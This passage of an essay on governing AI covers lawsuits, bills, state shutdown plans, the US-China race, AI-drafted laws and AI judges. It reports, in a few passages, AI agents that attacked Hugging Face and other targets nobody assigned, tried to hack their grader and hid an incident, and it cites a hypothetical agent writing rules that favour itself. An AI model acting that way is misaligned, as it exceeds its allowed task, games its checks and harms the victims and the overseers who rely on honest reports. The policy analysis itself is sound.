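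Existing laws can also cover harm caused by AI. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. By the start of October, a legal advocacy group had sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law (Görgen, 2026, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*). In November, the state's attorney general brought his own suit over attacks by OpenAI's agents. Courts may take years to decide such cases, but the plaintiffs didn't need a new law to bring them. However, lawsuits usually come after the damage has been done.

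### Pacing the frontier

The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from an open letter of July 2026. By September, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on the US government to support an international slowdown. Amodei then took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody had given them and had tried to hack the program that graded their performance. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He doesn't explain how he arrived at those figures.

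His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, as some banks do with government supervisors. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. They would need their governments' help, since some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other is complying.

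Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use an extra year or two to learn how to prevent this. His argument fits Collingridge's dilemma well, because the harm has become visible and he wants to act before the technology is entrenched.

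At the end of November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would slow AI development mainly through a waiting period, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei doesn't say what the thresholds should be. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own new models, and it has delayed training its next one by at least six weeks.

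It isn't clear how much this would slow AI. Suppose a company produces a new model every six months, and work on the next one stops during a 90-day wait. The cycle would lengthen from six months to nine, and the doubling time for task length might go from four months to six. Task length would still grow about a hundredfold over 40 months. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because the company could keep using its older models. The wait would give researchers time to examine each new system, but legislators working at the EU's speed would still be far behind.

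Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Several employees of AI companies support it. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, the level at which EU law also presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. During the pause, nobody could train or modify these systems, and people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

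In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), Karen Kornbluh describes the proposal as a ban on recursive self-improvement, but published accounts of the bill describe a ban on superintelligence and restrictions on systems that could help create it. The difference matters for enforcement because an inspector can check whether a company uses a model to design its successor, but would find it much harder to judge whether a model surpasses human ability "across most fields". TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when a broad set of improvements had gone too far.

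Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Casar answered Amodei's essay by saying that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better. Their disagreement goes beyond enforcement, because Amodei believes that careful companies can build very powerful AI safely and that extra time is therefore enough. If he is wrong, a slowdown would only postpone the danger.

### Would anyone slow down first?

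The most common objection to slowing AI down is that China would overtake the United States. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale University, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, describe one race inside another, in which American companies fear each other and their government fears China. Companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

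Landemore and Tang think both races resemble a stag hunt, a game from a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare alone. Each would rather share the stag, and chases the hare only if he expects someone else to leave first.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much trust this takes. Suppose that two countries get 4 each if both go slowly and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the slower one gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that the other country goes slowly, going slowly is worth 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Going slowly is better when *p* is more than two thirds. So a government needs to be fairly confident that its rival will go slowly, but it doesn't need to be forced to slow down.

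If racing ahead alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a country would do better to race whatever its rival did, even if the two trusted each other. That is the prisoner's dilemma Salib and Goldstein feared between people and AI. Landemore and Tang assume that a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. A general won't agree if he expects a lead in AI to bring lasting military superiority and thinks the danger of losing control is small. The dispute with China therefore depends partly on how dangerous each government thinks AI is.

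To build trust, Landemore and Tang want verification and a witness that every side finds credible. Evaluators who are invited by AI companies and apply those companies' own standards won't reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. Landemore and Tang propose that a citizens' assembly set the pace of AI development. Its members would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

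An assembly like this might choose a fairer pace than executives or generals would. It would also represent people in countries without a leading AI company, who currently have no say. But because it would be independent of governments, it would lack their powers. It couldn't inspect a data centre in Hangzhou or Texas unless the Chinese or American government let it, and it would have no obvious way to punish a country that cheated. The assembly could help make a slowdown legitimate, but only after someone else had worked out how to verify compliance.

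That problem is difficult because, as CFG points out, satellites can find large data centres but can't show whether a company is training a harmless language model there or one with military uses. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends starting a process at the United Nations and borrowing methods from arms control, which rivals designed for periods when they didn't trust each other. However, software is much easier to hide than missiles, which inspectors can count.

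The United States could also slow down alone for a while. Amodei estimates that its leading companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. If each 90-day wait used up three months of that lead, it would be gone after two to four waits. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and China's remote use of foreign data centres. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does and that the United States has other ways to slow China.

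Export controls have been unreliable so far. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers, though none had yet been shipped. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in other countries until the department issued a rule against it in November. Any plan that relies on the American lead over China to make room for a slowdown needs these controls to work much better.

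### Patients and incumbents

A slowdown would also delay whatever good AI does. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI is going to cure a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, delaying the cure by a year means 100,000 more people die.

The strength of this argument depends on what the law slows. Amodei's waiting period restricts only the use of a new model to build more advanced ones, so a hospital could use a model that had passed its safety tests in the meantime. Patients would lose much more under the Casar-Sanders bill, because it would also keep unreleased advanced systems out of use until the new department had staff and rules, which might take years.

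Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that rules for the largest developers would help those developers most. Freedom Bunker reports his argument that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

Lawmakers can partly meet the first complaint by exempting small companies. The framework Anthropic published in June applies to a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft federal bill the company later shared with members of Congress. A start-up wouldn't have to comply with the bill until it had grown very large.

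The draft better supports a different suspicion, that incumbents will write rules that are easy on themselves. The government could block a model only if officials could foresee that it might soon kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge. The bill would also override some state laws. Amodei was stricter in his essay at the end of November, where he wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to require more. Legislators would do well to compare what a company publishes with what it gives them in private.

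Le Pogam's complaint about officials is harder to answer, because a government that can stop dangerous models can also use that power to punish a company that has annoyed it. Court review reduces that danger, but it takes time.

### From promises to state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says these laws focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. They mostly require companies to disclose what they do and don't specify when companies must stop. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and has its own separate policy. A company could therefore satisfy the law with a document that has little effect on its decisions.

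In September, after the summer's incidents, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed dozens of AI bills and ordered a group of experts to recommend more. Two of the new laws set up a state register of AI auditors and a system of independent organisations to check AI models, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

The group's report, presented on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), goes well beyond disclosure.

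Under its recommendations, California would set safety standards itself, license the auditors and perhaps assign them to companies, so that auditors wouldn't depend on their customers' goodwill. A METR employee told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could also limit that automation.

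California's plan would let officials order a company to shut down an AI model in an emergency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that the order would take effect at once, and the company could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order when the danger passed. Anthropic's draft bill would instead involve a judge before the shutdown, and a few days' difference could matter a great deal if AI agents were spreading across the internet. But the California plan isn't law, and legislators can't introduce bills for it until they return on 7 December.

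The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a White House accord that they called "morally binding". It encourages companies to adopt internal controls and hire an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. Görgen reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said this committee is each company's own board. No public authority receives the audits or can punish a company that breaks its promises.

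OpenAI's conduct that summer shows why this might not be enough. The company learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Australia's public health system. It told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and then left the case out of its published list of incidents. A law with a 48-hour reporting deadline would have made the delay in telling the government an offence.

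As a first step, the United States and China agreed in September on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about the technology. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other. But it doesn't limit what either country builds, and Trump later said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI, according to Kornbluh.

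### Money and votes in November 2026

In the elections of 3 November, the Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. AI played some part in the result. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

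The poll question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about her electricity bill and a voter afraid of superintelligence would have given the same answer. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI was only the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash. But it cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if those rules slow development. Voters seem to want regulation, though the election doesn't show which kind.

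Two networks of political groups with money from the AI industry opposed each other in the midterm elections. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stricter AI rules and spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, wants lighter rules and spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two races still undecided.

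Those success rates, 59% and 85%, are weak evidence of which side voters preferred, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Matt Sledge's analysis of election filings, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), found that only 5% of such groups' direct spending went to closely fought races in the general election. Bot Mutiny, which summarises his figures, adds that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where parties choose their candidates. They spent $21.3 million of it on Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and who lost his race.

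This might persuade legislators elsewhere that writing an AI law is bad for their careers, but the two legislators who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado both won seats in Congress. Heavy spending also often failed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where they lost almost every statewide race. Money probably matters more in primaries, where few people vote, and in lobbying after the election, when hardly anyone is watching. Both networks also favour AI development, so people who want to stop it had no comparable funder.

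### Bills without a law

By the start of December, members of Congress had put forward several plans for binding rules, but none had become law.

| Proposal | Main provisions | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Casar, Sanders) | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | In committee; Sanders plans to revive it in January |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Developers must be able to shut systems down, and the government can order it | In committee |
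| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | The National Security Agency reviews powerful models before release | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Transparency, audits and incident reports | Trahan is revising it |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers | Outline only |

All except the first have sponsors from both parties. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act say it would be "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties in several areas. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revision would keep state laws that protect people more, but that her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to it. The dispute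 affects how quickly AI is regulated as well as how strictly, because a weak federal law that overrode the states would stop the governments that have moved fastest.

The Kill Switch Act shows what can go wrong when legislators hurry. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing. As written, it might not cover the attack that prompted it, which began inside a test with a model OpenAI hadn't released.

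Trump could veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even with every Democrat in favour, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. 80,000 Hours thinks Congress is unlikely to override a veto of strong rules at the present level of concern. It suggests that Congress could instead attach smaller measures to bills the president would find hard to refuse, such as the annual defence budget, and require company staff to testify under oath.

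### Failing, or late?

One reading of this record is that governance is failing. More than five years after the EU proposed its AI law, the rules for high-risk systems still don't apply. The American government asks companies to monitor themselves, and its centre for testing AI has about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the drug regulator spends overseeing medicines, according to Kornbluh. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it has doubled once since the attack on Hugging Face, and no new federal law has passed in that time.

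On the other reading, governments respond late but strongly once something has frightened people. The Hugging Face attack was followed within months by new laws and a detailed shutdown plan in California, lawsuits, an election in which AI mattered, and bills from both parties. 80,000 Hours says the attack and the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. It expects overcoming a veto would take another event at least as shocking.

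The second reading describes the states quite well, but so far Congress has been quick only to make proposals. This reading also depends on luck, because the next shock has to be bad enough to move Congress but mild enough to recover from. Some harms may never produce a shock. For example, if a benefits office slowly loses the staff who could question its AI, no single event will prompt legislators to act.

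Laws passed after a disaster can also be bad. 80,000 Hours expects that the legislators who join the debate then will know less about AI, and that some will want to punish companies whether or not this makes anyone safer. It therefore advises people to draft good legislation now, much as Drexler wants people to draft international agreements before governments are ready for them.

### Deadlines that do something

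Legislators can also write laws that don't depend on officials acting promptly. The US Congress usually passes a broad statute and leaves an agency to fill in the details, which can take years. Kornbluh thinks this method has weakened because the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. She wants Congress to set specific duties and firm deadlines, with default rules that take effect if an agency misses a deadline.

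Congress did this with hazardous waste in 1984. It told the Environmental Protection Agency to decide how companies must treat various wastes before burying them, and set a series of deadlines. If the agency missed the last one, in May 1990, burying the remaining wastes would become illegal. This gave companies that needed to dispose of their waste a reason to want the agency to finish, and it issued the last large group of standards that month.

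A similar law for AI might give an agency six months to publish safety standards, as Senator Mark Kelly's plan does. It might also forbid the release of the most powerful models if the agency published nothing by then. Six months is one and a half doublings at the four-month rate, compared with ten for the EU's high-risk rules.

When a government review of an AI model runs past its deadline, the law's default determines who benefits from the delay. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill gives the government 30 days to review a model, with the option of 30 more. If the government doesn't finish in time, the company may release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A company that expects a bad result could then gain by sending the reviewers 10,000 pages in the final week. If the model had to stay unreleased until the review was finished, the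 same company would want to answer every question quickly. The default matters even more under a president who dislikes regulation, since he could defeat a law with a permissive default by not having the reviews done.

A strict default could also do harm, for example by keeping a safe and useful model out of hospitals because an office was short of staff. An agency could avoid the default by publishing weak standards on time, so Kornbluh would let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the law.

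A legislature can always move its own deadline. The EU's high-risk rules had a fixed starting date, but legislators postponed them when the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. American companies facing a ban on new models would have strong reason to ask Congress for a similar delay, and they have shown that they can afford to lobby heavily.

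## Can law change quickly and still be law?

A deadline can make an agency write rules sooner, and AI could help it meet even a very short deadline. But people also need time to find out about a rule, understand it and arrange their lives around it. If rules change faster than people can do this, the government is still giving orders, but it is doubtful whether those orders are law.

### Eight ways to fail

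The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out what law requires in *The Morality of Law* (1964), using a story about a king called Rex who wants to give his subjects good laws and keeps failing. At first Rex makes no rules and decides each dispute as it arises. Then he writes a code but keeps it secret. Later attempts apply only to things people have already done, are too obscure to understand, contradict themselves, or demand the impossible. When he produces a decent code, he amends it so often that nobody can follow it, and his judgments have little to do with what it says.

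Fuller's eight requirements are the opposites of these failures. Laws should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and stable, and officials should apply them as written. Every real legal system falls short somewhere, but Fuller thought that a system that failed completely on even one requirement would not be a legal system at all, because people would have no rules to follow.

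The philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that a government could meet all eight of Fuller's requirements and still be cruel. He was right, so meeting them doesn't show that a law is good for people. But people who can't tell what the law is will find it hard to plan their lives, or to object to a bad rule before it hurts them.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt applies several of Fuller's requirements to AI. AI that writes rules at superhuman speed could change the law too often for people to know what it is on a given day. People might be unable to follow the AI's reasoning, and the AI might require precautions against more risks than any person could monitor. Rules that adapt in real time would be neither general nor public, and Kolt thinks they would amount to arbitrary power. He concedes in a footnote that AI could also make laws more consistent.

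### A rule that changes every Monday

Suppose a government tops up low wages with a benefit. Claimants keep the full benefit if they earn up to £120 a week, and lose 60p of it for each pound they earn above that. An AI system resets the £120 limit every Monday, using the latest figures on rents, wages and public spending. The government sensibly wants families to get help with a sudden rise in rents within days, instead of waiting for the next budget.

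| Requirement | How the weekly rule does |
|---|---|
| General | One limit for everybody passes. A separate limit for each claimant would fail. |
| Public | A website can publish every version, but a claimant has to know which one covered the week she worked. |
| Prospective | The rule fails if Monday's limit applies to wages from the week before. |
| Clear | "£120" is clear. A formula with 300 variables isn't. |
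| Consistent | AI could check each version against the rest of tax and benefit law. |
| Possible to obey | Claimants can't report their earnings by Sunday if their payslips arrive on Wednesday. |
| Stable | The limit can change 52 times a year. |
| Applied as written | Software could apply every version exactly, as long as its code matches the published text. |

The government could fix many of these problems by starting each new limit the following week, moving the reporting deadline and keeping the formula short. But the rule would still be unstable as long as it changed every week.

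Suppose a cleaner agrees her shifts three weeks ahead, and the earnings limit for her benefit changes randomly each Monday, typically by about £10 up or down. Three of these changes typically add up to about £17 (10 × √3). If she earns more than the limit, her benefit could easily be £10 higher or lower than she expected when she took the shifts. The rule she planned around was public and clear, but it was no longer in force when she got paid.

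Learning a new rule also takes time. If people need *k* weeks to learn a rule and each version lasts *L* weeks, they know the current version for a fraction 1 − *k*/*L* of the time, or never if *k* is at least as large as *L*. Suppose news of a change takes six weeks to reach most claimants through leaflets, advice centres and friends. They would know the current version 88% of the time if the rule changed yearly and 54% of the time if it changed quarterly. If it changed monthly or weekly, each version would be replaced before they learned it.

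Fast rules can work when *k* is small. Some British motorways have electronic signs that change the speed limit within minutes to suit the traffic. Drivers see the new limit just before it applies and need only a few seconds to slow down, so hardly anyone thinks this threatens the rule of law. Krier's proposed noise and parking rules, which would adjust like a thermostat, might work for the same reason. Rules on benefits, tenancies or schooling are different because people make commitments months ahead. The cleaner would not get her shifts back even if an app announced each change instantly.

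Software could do much better than people at meeting the final requirement, that officials apply rules as written. Clerks working with 52 versions of a rule would mix them up. But if the code differs from the published text, the code determines what people receive, and the same error reaches everyone. In Australia, an automated scheme called Robodebt estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their yearly income, although the law based payments on what they earned in each fortnight. Someone who worked for half the year and claimed for the other half could appear to have underreported their income. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and it later refunded hundreds of thousands of debts. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so more intelligent software might have avoided the mistake. But better software would not have stopped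 officials from keeping the scheme running despite warnings about its legality.

### What governments have tried

Porto Alegre, a city in southern Brazil, passed what was probably the first law known to have been written by a chatbot. In 2023 a councillor, Ramiro Rosário, gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt asking for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. All 36 councillors voted for it, and Rosário revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had drafted it. He said that if he had told them earlier, they wouldn't even have held a vote.

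The ordinance dealt with one small problem, so it is weak evidence of how well AI would draft a tax code. It is better evidence about the councillors, who read a short text, liked it and passed it without knowing its origin. But councillors often don't know whether an aide or a lobbyist wrote a bill. They could judge this one by its contents, which would be harder to do with 900 pages.

The United Arab Emirates has a much larger plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to help write and amend laws, track their effects through court rulings and public services, and suggest changes. Officials said this could cut the time needed to make laws by up to 70%, but that is the government's own forecast, not evidence that the approach works. In June 2025 the government added that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January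 2026. Even a successful trial would be hard to apply to a democracy. Faster lawmaking is most likely to cut short legislative review and public objection, but the UAE's national assembly is only advisory and its people have few formal ways to object to a law.

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Gemini, Google's AI model. Officials hoped to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and one said that Gemini could produce the first draft in about 20 minutes. The department's top lawyer told staff that rules didn't have to be perfect, only good enough. That standard may be too low for a department that writes the safety rules for aircraft, cars and pipelines.

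The department still can't turn a 20-minute draft straight into law. With some exceptions, American agencies have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones, and a court can strike down a rule the agency can't justify. An agency that can't explain why Gemini's draft uses a particular safety margin would have trouble defending it. If courts start throwing out carelessly drafted rules, the department could end up with fewer working rules than if it had drafted them more slowly.

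### AI on the bench

Judges have started using AI too. Surveys suggest that most American federal judges use it in some way, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner. One appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer didn't decide the case. Private arbitration may come to rely on AI more heavily, and sooner, since the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform intended to make decisions much cheaper.

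Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that earlier researchers had run with 31 federal judges. Each judge decided an appeal in a war crimes case drawn from a real one at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The researchers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent.

Sympathy for the defendant affected the human judges' decisions, but precedent had no clear effect. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment, and Posner and Saran couldn't get it to behave like a judge by changing its instructions. With only about eight judges for each version, the experiment can't show precisely how much sympathy matters, but it suggests that a model can come closer than experienced judges to applying the law as written.

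In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave a newer GPT model a dispute in which a court had to decide which state's law applied. Some states use a fixed rule, such as applying the law of the place where the injury happened. Others use a standard that leaves more to judgment, such as applying the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while federal judges did so 52% of the time. The judges did somewhat better under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to a passage quoted on Hacker News.

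Jonathan Choi, a law professor, reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He tested how models interpret words in legal texts and found that their answers varied greatly with the phrasing of the question, the choice of model and the way he processed the output. He also found that leading models were poor at judging what ordinary people take words to mean, partly because of the training they receive after first learning from text.

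These results are compatible, because the experiments tested different skills. Posner and Saran chose problems to which the law gave a definite answer, and the model found it. Choi chose questions like the one about the trampoline, where there may be no rule to look up. His finding is more worrying for courts, since most disputes reach a judge because the parties can't agree on what the law means. If the phrasing of the question affects the answer, whoever writes the prompt has some control over the verdict.

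Consistent judges can also be wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who sentenced defendants in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, while acknowledging the limits of that benchmark. Suppose judges give between four and twelve years for the same crime, averaging eight, and a model always gives eleven. Defendants' sentences would no longer depend on which judge they got, but each defendant would serve three years more than the judges' average.

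Posner doesn't want AI to replace judges, despite his results. In a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." He also points out that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. And he thinks that judges' published opinions don't fully explain how they decide, so a model trained on them learns only the published explanation.

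He has a good reason to want a person there, even though the judges in these experiments followed the law less closely than the software did, and so did worse on Fuller's eighth requirement. If the public wants judges to show mercy to sympathetic defendants, legislators can write that discretion into the law so that judges don't have to bend a strict rule in secret.

### The institutions behind the rules

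In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" and think AI would damage law even if it usually gave the right answers. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and expectations of a field such as law or medicine, rather than its courts or hospitals. These norms survive because people inside an institution learn from one another, take responsibility for their decisions and sometimes refuse to go along with a bad one. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI erodes expertise, removes chances to reflect and disagree, and isolates people from each other.

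One of their examples is a taxpayer who receives a demand for $100,000. When she disputes it, officials tell her that a new AI system found the debt, that nobody knows exactly how, and that the system is unbiased and doesn't make mistakes. Even if she owes the money, she can't check the claim, argue with the reasoning or work out what to do differently next year. She also can't tell whether someone in the same position would get the same bill. Fuller's requirements help explain what is wrong, because a tax code might be public while the rule officials apply is hidden in the software.

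They also mention Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false and didn't report it to his superiors as an attack. Software might also have caught that error, or never made it. Their point is that someone in the chain of command could doubt the machine and was willing to risk his career by doing so. A benefits office with no such person would keep paying the wrong amounts until someone outside noticed.

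Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied by asking "relative to what?" In a summary reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he says that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with courts, universities and newspapers as they ought to be. In real courts, many people can't afford a lawyer, wait months for a hearing and get a decision they don't understand. For someone facing eviction alone, the alternative to an imperfect AI adviser is often no adviser. Perlman wants people to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of particular uses of AI. He disclosed that Claude had been very helpful in drafting his response.

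Paul Horwitz, reviewing both papers for Jotwell, suggests that they differ on how to treat risk. Perlman recommends ordinary cost-benefit analysis, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as asking for precaution because the loss might be catastrophic and permanent. Horwitz adds that commitment to institutions was fading long before chatbots arrived, so AI may be speeding up an existing decline.

Perlman has the better argument about helping people use the law. An AI system that explains an eviction notice to a tenant gives her help she didn't have before, and she can ignore it. His comparison works less well when the state uses AI to decide her case. A bad model could mishandle every claim in the country, while a bad clerk might mishandle a few hundred, and if the model also replaced the clerk's colleagues, there would be fewer people who might notice the errors. An average improvement in accuracy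 therefore isn't enough to justify letting AI make the decisions, though this risk doesn't make the destruction of courts inevitable, contrary to what Hartzog and Silbey's title suggests.

### When nobody gets away with anything

Governments have always enforced laws patchily because they lack the staff to do more. Kolt warns that AI could bring "perfect enforcement", in which officials detect and punish even the smallest offence. For some laws this would be welcome, because governments lose large sums to tax evasion and patchy enforcement lets police concentrate on neighbourhoods or people they dislike.

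But legislators set today's penalties expecting most offenders to escape. Suppose the fine for parking on a yellow line is £100 and wardens catch one driver in twenty. Parking there then costs £5 on average. If cameras catch everyone, it costs £100, so the law becomes twenty times as harsh although nobody has voted to change it. A government that introduces such cameras ought to revise the fine at the same time.

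Kolt is more concerned about bad laws that people can't resist. Black students who sat at whites-only lunch counters in the American South in 1960 broke the law or risked arrest, and their protests helped end segregation. If police had been able to identify every organiser and stop each sit-in before it began, far fewer people would have seen one. People who want to challenge a law in court might also be punished before a judge hears their case.

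Perfect enforcement may not last, either. Whoever controls the system can tell it to overlook some offences, perhaps to help a company or to punish only the government's opponents. Selective enforcement would then return with much greater reach. An audit could reveal some of this by giving the system test cases in which different people commit the same offence and checking whether it treats them alike.

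### The same few models

Only a few companies make leading AI models, so a legislature's drafting assistant, an agency's claims system and a court's research tool may all run on the same one. Kolt warns of a "legal monoculture", in which a bias or gap in that model would affect how officials write, interpret and enforce laws.

Review catches fewer errors when the same AI model both decides claims and checks the decisions. Suppose an AI system decides 100,000 claims and wrongly refuses 5,000. If an independent reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes, 1,000 people still lose money they were owed. A reviewer built on the same model might miss most of the errors that model makes and catch only 20%, so 4,000 people would lose money. These numbers are invented, but an agency could measure the real ones by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches, just as it could test its staff.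 Buying the second system from a different company would help, although the two might still share some mistakes.

AI may also help write the rules that govern AI. Kolt imagines an agent drafting lenient cryptocurrency regulations because strict ones would hinder its own transactions. He sees an early version of the problem in the document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, which guides how its Claude models behave. Its listed authors are five employees and several Claude models, and the employees describe the models as valued colleagues who sometimes wrote the first draft.

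A company's guidance for its product isn't a law, and the employees decided what to keep. An older kind of conflict of interest may matter more for now. The US Department of Transportation regulates driverless cars, and Google, which makes Gemini, shares a parent company with Waymo, which operates them. There is no evidence that Gemini favours Waymo. But a department wouldn't let Waymo's lawyers write the first draft of its driverless car rules in private, and it should be at least as careful with software from Waymo's sister company. It could have a rival's model draft the same rule, then compare the two drafts and publish both.

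The legal theorist Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that law can restrain AI at all. He argues that autonomous AI escapes the distinction between legal and illegal because it isn't a legal person and threats of punishment don't motivate it. That might be true of an agent that runs on computers around the world and controls its own money. The argument is much less convincing for AI used by a government. A court can overturn a refusal of benefits without deciding whether the software is a person, because an agency is still responsible for the refusal.

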